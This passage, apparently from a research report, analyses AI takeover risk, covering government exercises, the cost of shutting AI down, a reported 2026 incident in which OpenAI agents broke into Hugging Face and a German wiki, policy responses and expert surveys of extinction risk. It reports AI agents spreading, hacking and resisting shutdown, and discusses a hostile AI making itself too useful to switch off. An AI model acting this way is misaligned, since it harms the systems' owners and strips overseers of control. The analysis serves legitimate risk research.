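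The exercises are better evidence of what people would decide than of whether those decisions would work. Nobody played the AI, so no countermeasure could succeed or fail against it, and the organisers had decided in advance that the agents would spread. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. Still, the confusion about who was to blame was realistic. A year later, Hugging Face and OpenAI spent days investigating the same agents without realising they were the same.

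Governments can at least practise responding to an AI crisis. Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in another *Infinite Potential* report, cover ten of them, in which 119 participants dealt with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Officials won't learn from rehearsal whether a shutdown would work, but they might learn whom to call before a crisis begins.

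### The price of switching AI off

Even people who know about a threat may decide to live with it. Suppose there is a probability *p* that an AI is hostile and will succeed if people leave it alone, causing a loss *L*. Switching it off costs *C* and works with probability *s*. Switching it off is worth the cost if

$$p > \frac{C}{sL}$$

Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. If switching the AI off would do 1 unit of harm and is certain to work, people should do it when the probability of disaster is above 0.1%. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on the AI, so that switching it off would do 100 units of harm, the threshold rises to 10%. If the AI has also spread so widely that a shutdown would work only half the time, the threshold rises to 20%, and people could strongly suspect the AI by then and still leave it running.

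A more capable AI is more useful, so people build more of their lives around it. This can make it more disruptive to shut down, even if it deceives no one. A hostile AI could therefore protect itself from shutdown by doing its job well.

If a single sensible person decided for everybody, the threshold would stay tiny whatever the sacrifice, because the possible loss is enormous if it includes extinction. In practice, the people deciding disagree about both the probability and the loss, and some would have to sacrifice more than others. A company that switches off its best model loses customers immediately, while the whole world shares the benefit.

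Dependence can also make it harder to judge the probability. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) describes a future in which AI companies have automated their own research. People would be like a board of directors overseeing a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would rely on the AIs to explain what was happening. They might then need strong evidence before switching the AIs off, but get most of their evidence from the AIs.

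The law can require an off switch but can't ensure that using it would cause little disruption. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note that the European Union's AI Act calls for ways to deactivate certain systems safely, but they consider it debatable how well these would work in practice.

People could prepare in advance to limit the disruption. Players in RAND's exercises wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and secure communications that would survive a large cyberattack. Avoiding dependence on any one model would also help. OpenAI was able to give up its research model in July because it had others, and a hospital could drop a suspect system much more easily if it could change suppliers overnight. Having alternatives would help little if the replacement had the same hostile goal, or if people had reason to distrust every capable model.

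### Defenders with AI

Attackers and defenders with access to the same AI may not benefit equally. Suppose a software company publishes a fix for a flaw. A hospital takes 40 days to install it, and criminals need 30 days to work out from the fix how to attack machines that don't have it yet. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the criminals' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 39 days, however quickly AI helped the company write the fix. The model GLM 5.3 exploited this kind of gap when it built attacks on Firefox from security patches that had not reached users.

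AI can already do much of the work of repairing software. In the 2025 final of a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and repaired 43 of them. But the systems weren't racing an attacker, and nobody had to persuade thousands of hospitals to install the fixes. If writing fixes becomes very easy, delays in installing them will matter more than how intelligent either side's AI is.

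Simple precautions still stop some attacks. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos told senators about one on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). An AI system directed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette thinks AI mostly makes existing kinds of attack faster and easier, which is good news for organisations that already defend against them. But he said many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff or money to monitor their networks properly.

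Defenders may also have worse AI than attackers. In July, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model because American ones refused to analyse the attack. Those refusals were partly a result of government policy. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the Trump administration had made companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. Such a restriction makes sense against criminals who would otherwise use the same service, but it doesn't constrain an AI running without safeguards inside its developer's own systems, and it can leave that AI's victims with weaker tools.

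Frustration over this led Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations to form the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promises to share open models and tools with defenders. Platformer regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort. It also points out that a company can suspend a criminal's account on a private model, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Giving vetted security teams access to the strongest private models would avoid some of this trade-off, although small utilities might not pass the vetting or have staff to use the models.

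A harder problem is how much authority to give the defending AI. The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* suggests that people who give their AI only simple, predictable orders might lose to an opponent that acts at superhuman speed. To keep up, they might have to hand the whole defence to AI systems. If those systems were disloyal, this would bring about the takeover people were trying to prevent.

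The post also discusses Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", the idea that people with AI that is truly on their side can copy any strategy a hostile AI uses to gain influence. People who start with 99% of the world's resources should then keep roughly 99% of the influence. The assumption is most plausible for economic competition. It is weaker for violence, because a hostile AI could threaten to release a pathogen that kills people but not machines, and people could not usefully threaten the same in return. Even loyal AI of equal capability might therefore not protect people from every kind of attack.

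Another forum post, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, argues that defences able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would be valuable whoever controlled it, including a terrorist, a rogue state or an AI company trying to seize power. This makes them worth pursuing even for people who doubt that an AI would ever develop hostile goals, though they would still be difficult to build.

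### What people did after the summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face gave governments and companies a public warning without doing much lasting damage. The responses below were mostly voluntary.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Was it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI promised a thorough review and a technical report | No |
| Late July | Nvidia and others formed their alliance | No |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive called for an immediate slowdown in AI development | No |
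| 29 September | A legal group sued OpenAI | Only if the court rules against OpenAI |
| 30 September | A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI | No |
| 5 November | METR published its assessment of research at Anthropic | No |

OpenAI's preparedness framework already seemed to cover the situation. It says that if a model reaches the "critical" level of hacking ability, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Platformer reported that AI safety experts took the July attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached that level. OpenAI did not answer when Platformer asked whether the policy applied. The company has since produced GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are much better at hacking. This didn't necessarily break the policy, since OpenAI may have specified the safeguards first, but OpenAI both wrote the policy and decides when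 it applies.

*Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported an appeal that Dario Amodei made in the same essay as the botnet forecast. Two months later, Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record for general capability. Each company has a reason to wait for the others to slow down first, so an appeal from one of them is unlikely to slow anyone down unless it leads to an agreement or a law.

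The lawsuit could have more force. In it, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-access law and asks a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the case meritless. At the Senate hearing the next day, the law professor Paul Ohm said existing laws might cover such incidents, but that criminal statutes usually require proof of what a human intended. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for certain kinds of harm even if nobody can prove it was careless.

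Liu reports that senators disagreed about whether the United States could safely slow down. Joni Ernst expected China to continue regardless. Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet and social media, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy. Andy Kim worried that many incidents never become public. According to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), OpenAI had apparently known for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki and had not disclosed it.

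This slow start is consistent with RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, which suggested that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. In early 2025, 24 experts rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measures for the study and became more sceptical with each round of questions. Karnofsky had likewise guessed that scattered incidents would not stop the world from using AI. A deadlier incident might provoke a much stronger response, as the fictional deaths in Los Angeles did in RAND's exercises, though the players there did not have to pay for the shutdowns they ordered.

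By December, outside evaluators had gained better access to at least one company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. For the assessment METR published in November, Anthropic provided extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check the accompanying assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

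## Surveys and forecasts of expert opinion

Most people can't examine an AI company's private evidence, so they ask what experts believe. The answers vary greatly depending on who takes part and how the question is worded.

### What AI researchers say

The most cited survey is from October 2023, when AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. One question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The question covers both extinction and takeover, so the answers don't show which one people had in mind.

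The survey asked about similar outcomes in four ways. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. That is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Mentioning loss of control may have made a disaster easier to imagine.

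In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich makes a more basic objection, that the framing of the questions promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. A team at University College London avoided this problem by asking over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concludes that researchers mostly worry about other things. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction might still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

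The choice of people matters far more than the wording.

| Who answered | Median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| 59 leading figures in existential risk and AI safety, February 2026 | 25% (before 2100) |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | about 50% |

People who expect a disaster are more likely to work on preventing one or to attend events about it. Familiarity with the arguments may also matter. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power and avoid shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. The arguments may persuade people who read them, or people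 who are already worried may be more likely to read them.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) describes a survey that put the 2023 question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their answer is hardly an independent opinion, because models learn from human writing, including much argument about this question.

More recent surveys of people have mostly asked about policy. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in one survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers 111 national security practitioners, who presumably know more than most AI researchers about how states respond to attacks. The institute says in *Safety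 Takes a Back Seat* that 61% of them thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached their threshold for pushing to maintain American leadership in AI. Since respondents could set their own thresholds, this doesn't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

A quick survey gives people little reason to think hard. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament in which participants wrote out their reasons, tried to persuade one another and could earn money for good forecasts. Forecasts about distant events, such as those for 2100, could not be checked in time to pay the winners, so for these the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

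The participants included 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The table gives each group's median for outcomes that AI causes by 2100.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and debate barely changed either group's estimates. They disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all, and less about how often a catastrophe would end in extinction. Dividing the second row by the first puts that chance at about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, though this is rough because the medians may come from different people.

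Earlier estimates may have influenced some of the experts' answers. The organisers gave participants a list of seven previous estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%, and people often stay close to a number they have just seen. In a survey of the public, answers about extinction changed with the format, either because some people gave odds instead of percentages or because they saw different examples of probabilities first.

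The tournament's forecasts of AI progress have been inaccurate. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the forecasts of computing costs and of spending on the largest training run also proved wrong within a few years.

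These errors are a good reason to distrust low estimates of risk from people who expected AI to stay weak for decades, but not from people who expected powerful AI to fail against human resistance, because nothing has tested that second belief. The AI experts were less wrong about the Olympiad than the superforecasters, but knowing how quickly models will learn mathematics doesn't mean knowing how governments would respond to an attack.

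### Slow progress and rapid progress

In 2025 the institute began surveying a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel has also underestimated AI at times. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In late 2025 the institute found that models had outpaced most panellists' near-term expectations on hard programming problems (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*).

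Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closer than any other survey to asking how risk depends on capability. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panellists answered for two different worlds. In one, AI progress is slow and by 2030 AI is only a capable assistant. In the other, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

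| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts think that much greater capability would make a catastrophe this century about five times as likely, but their estimates don't separate the chance that a hostile AI makes an attempt from the chance that the attempt succeeds. The 2% estimate for the slow world could combine a 20% chance of an attempt with a 10% chance that it works. The 10% estimate for the rapid world could then mean that an attempt is certain but still has a 10% chance of working, or that an attempt is no more likely than before but has a 50% chance of working. The question also includes catastrophes in which no one had a hostile goal, such as an accident with an automated weapon.

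In their written reasons, optimistic and pessimistic panellists agreed that faster progress would be more dangerous because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The survey closed a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't show whether that warning changed anyone's mind.

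When the Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel, it misread one of its own questions and reported that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The question had asked people to predict what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best. Someone certain that 23% of panellists would pick it would answer 23%, and so would someone who saw a 23% chance that everyone would. The blogger titotal explained the error, and the institute corrected its report, according to a note under its *Introducing LEAP*.

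### Worried and sceptical forecasters compare notes

After the tournament, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for the source of their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group, all of them experts in the field, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

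Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours each on the project and could summarise their opponents' arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case does not seem to explain the gap. They then looked for questions that would be resolved before 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR's judgement in early 2026 that agents could start rogue deployments but not make them robust bears closely on this question about ability but does not settle it. Yet participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

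The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about speed. If AI becomes dangerous slowly, people have time to notice problems and build defences.

The project's numbers are hard to apply to takeover because its definition of catastrophe excludes a takeover in which the AI keeps the economy growing and most people alive. The worried group's median forecast was a 32% chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, which was higher than its forecast for an existential catastrophe.

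### Where optimists and pessimists part

*Why They Disagree* reaches a similar conclusion without bringing people together. The September 2026 version used AI models to extract arguments about AI from nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. For existential risk, it compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and traced each disagreement to its roots. About 40% of the roots were claims about causes, 26% were forecasts, and only 11% were about values.

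The pairing of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, is a good example. Their disagreement had three roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up;
- whether well-behaved AIs could defeat rogue ones and make failures recoverable;
- whether the history of people inventing countermeasures is any guide to a disaster that allows no second chance.

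All three are about whether people could respond successfully. LeCun also argued that people have no good reason to build a desire for domination into AI, but the study found nothing in Yampolskiy's argument that contradicted this.

The study lists 70 causal stories that guests told about existential risk and groups them under five questions. Two of the questions, how fast AI will become powerful and whether people can engineer its motives and keep control, cover 33 of the stories. The table sorts those 33 by whether they mainly concern an AI's ability to succeed or its wish to try. The study doesn't sort them this way, and some could go in either column.

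| | Ability to succeed | Wish to try | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists' stories | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Pessimists' stories | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Arguments that use them, both sides | 81 | 36 | 3 |

About two-thirds of the stories concern ability. The other 37 are mostly about human misuse, AI's benefits, and whether it is too early to worry. Many of the stories about ability cover how soon powerful AI will arrive or whether safety research will keep pace with it, but few cover what a very capable AI could do once people were fighting back.

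In the pessimists' most common story, which twelve guests told in some version, a superintelligence displaces humans because its goals leave no place for them. Most of the story explains why the AI would want to act. Its success comes only in the last step and is treated as a result of being capable enough. Only four guests claimed that a much more intelligent AI could model, predict and exploit people, which is a reason to expect it to succeed.

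Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and they answer the questions the host asks. About three-quarters of the conclusions also depended on at least one unstated premise that the AI models had to supply. Two human reviewers accepted nearly all the extracted arguments they checked, but some guests might reject the premises attributed to them.

### Single opinions from 2026

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the probability of "doom" ranging from below 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for Yampolskiy, and warns that people mean different things by the word. Its 46% figure for Paul Christiano, for example, comes from a 2023 post and covers every way humanity might irreversibly spoil its future soon after building powerful AI. In the same post, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

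In 2026, several people at AI companies publicly warned of human extinction or loss of control over AI. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, reports that Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a "real risk" that AI will outrun people's ability to control it but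 gives no probability.

Shendruk objects that a figure like 10% sounds scientific although no data support it. The objection is fair, since there is no record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate. Such figures also change as people repeat them. For example, Shendruk's own article changes "within the next decade" to "by 2030". But a rough number is clearer than "meaningful risk", which could mean 1% to one reader and 40% to another. The people who give these figures have seen unreleased models, so they may know more than outsiders about what AI can do, but they have no special knowledge of how armies, power companies or ordinary people would fight back. Amodei's botnet forecast is more useful in one respect, because it specifies a kind of damage and a date, so it can be checked.

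### The question that surveys leave out

Almost no survey asks how likely an AI would be to succeed at a large-scale hostile goal if it tried. RAND's extinction study considered success separately from the likelihood of an attempt, but it gave no probability. The probability of success can't be derived from estimates of overall risk either, because they also depend on how likely an attempt is.

A better survey would describe a specific attempt. It could ask respondents to suppose, for example, that 10,000 hostile copies of a current model were running on stolen computers and that governments found out within a week. Respondents would estimate the chance that the copies still controlled anything important a year later. They would answer again for a model as good as the best human experts at everything, and for one far better than that. Comparing the answers would show how much respondents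 think capability matters, and repeating the questions with governments that never found out would show the same for secrecy.

The answers would still be opinions about something nobody has seen. Surveyors could find out whose opinions deserve attention by also asking the same people to predict results that will arrive soon, such as how often next year's models will beat an active defender on a practice network.
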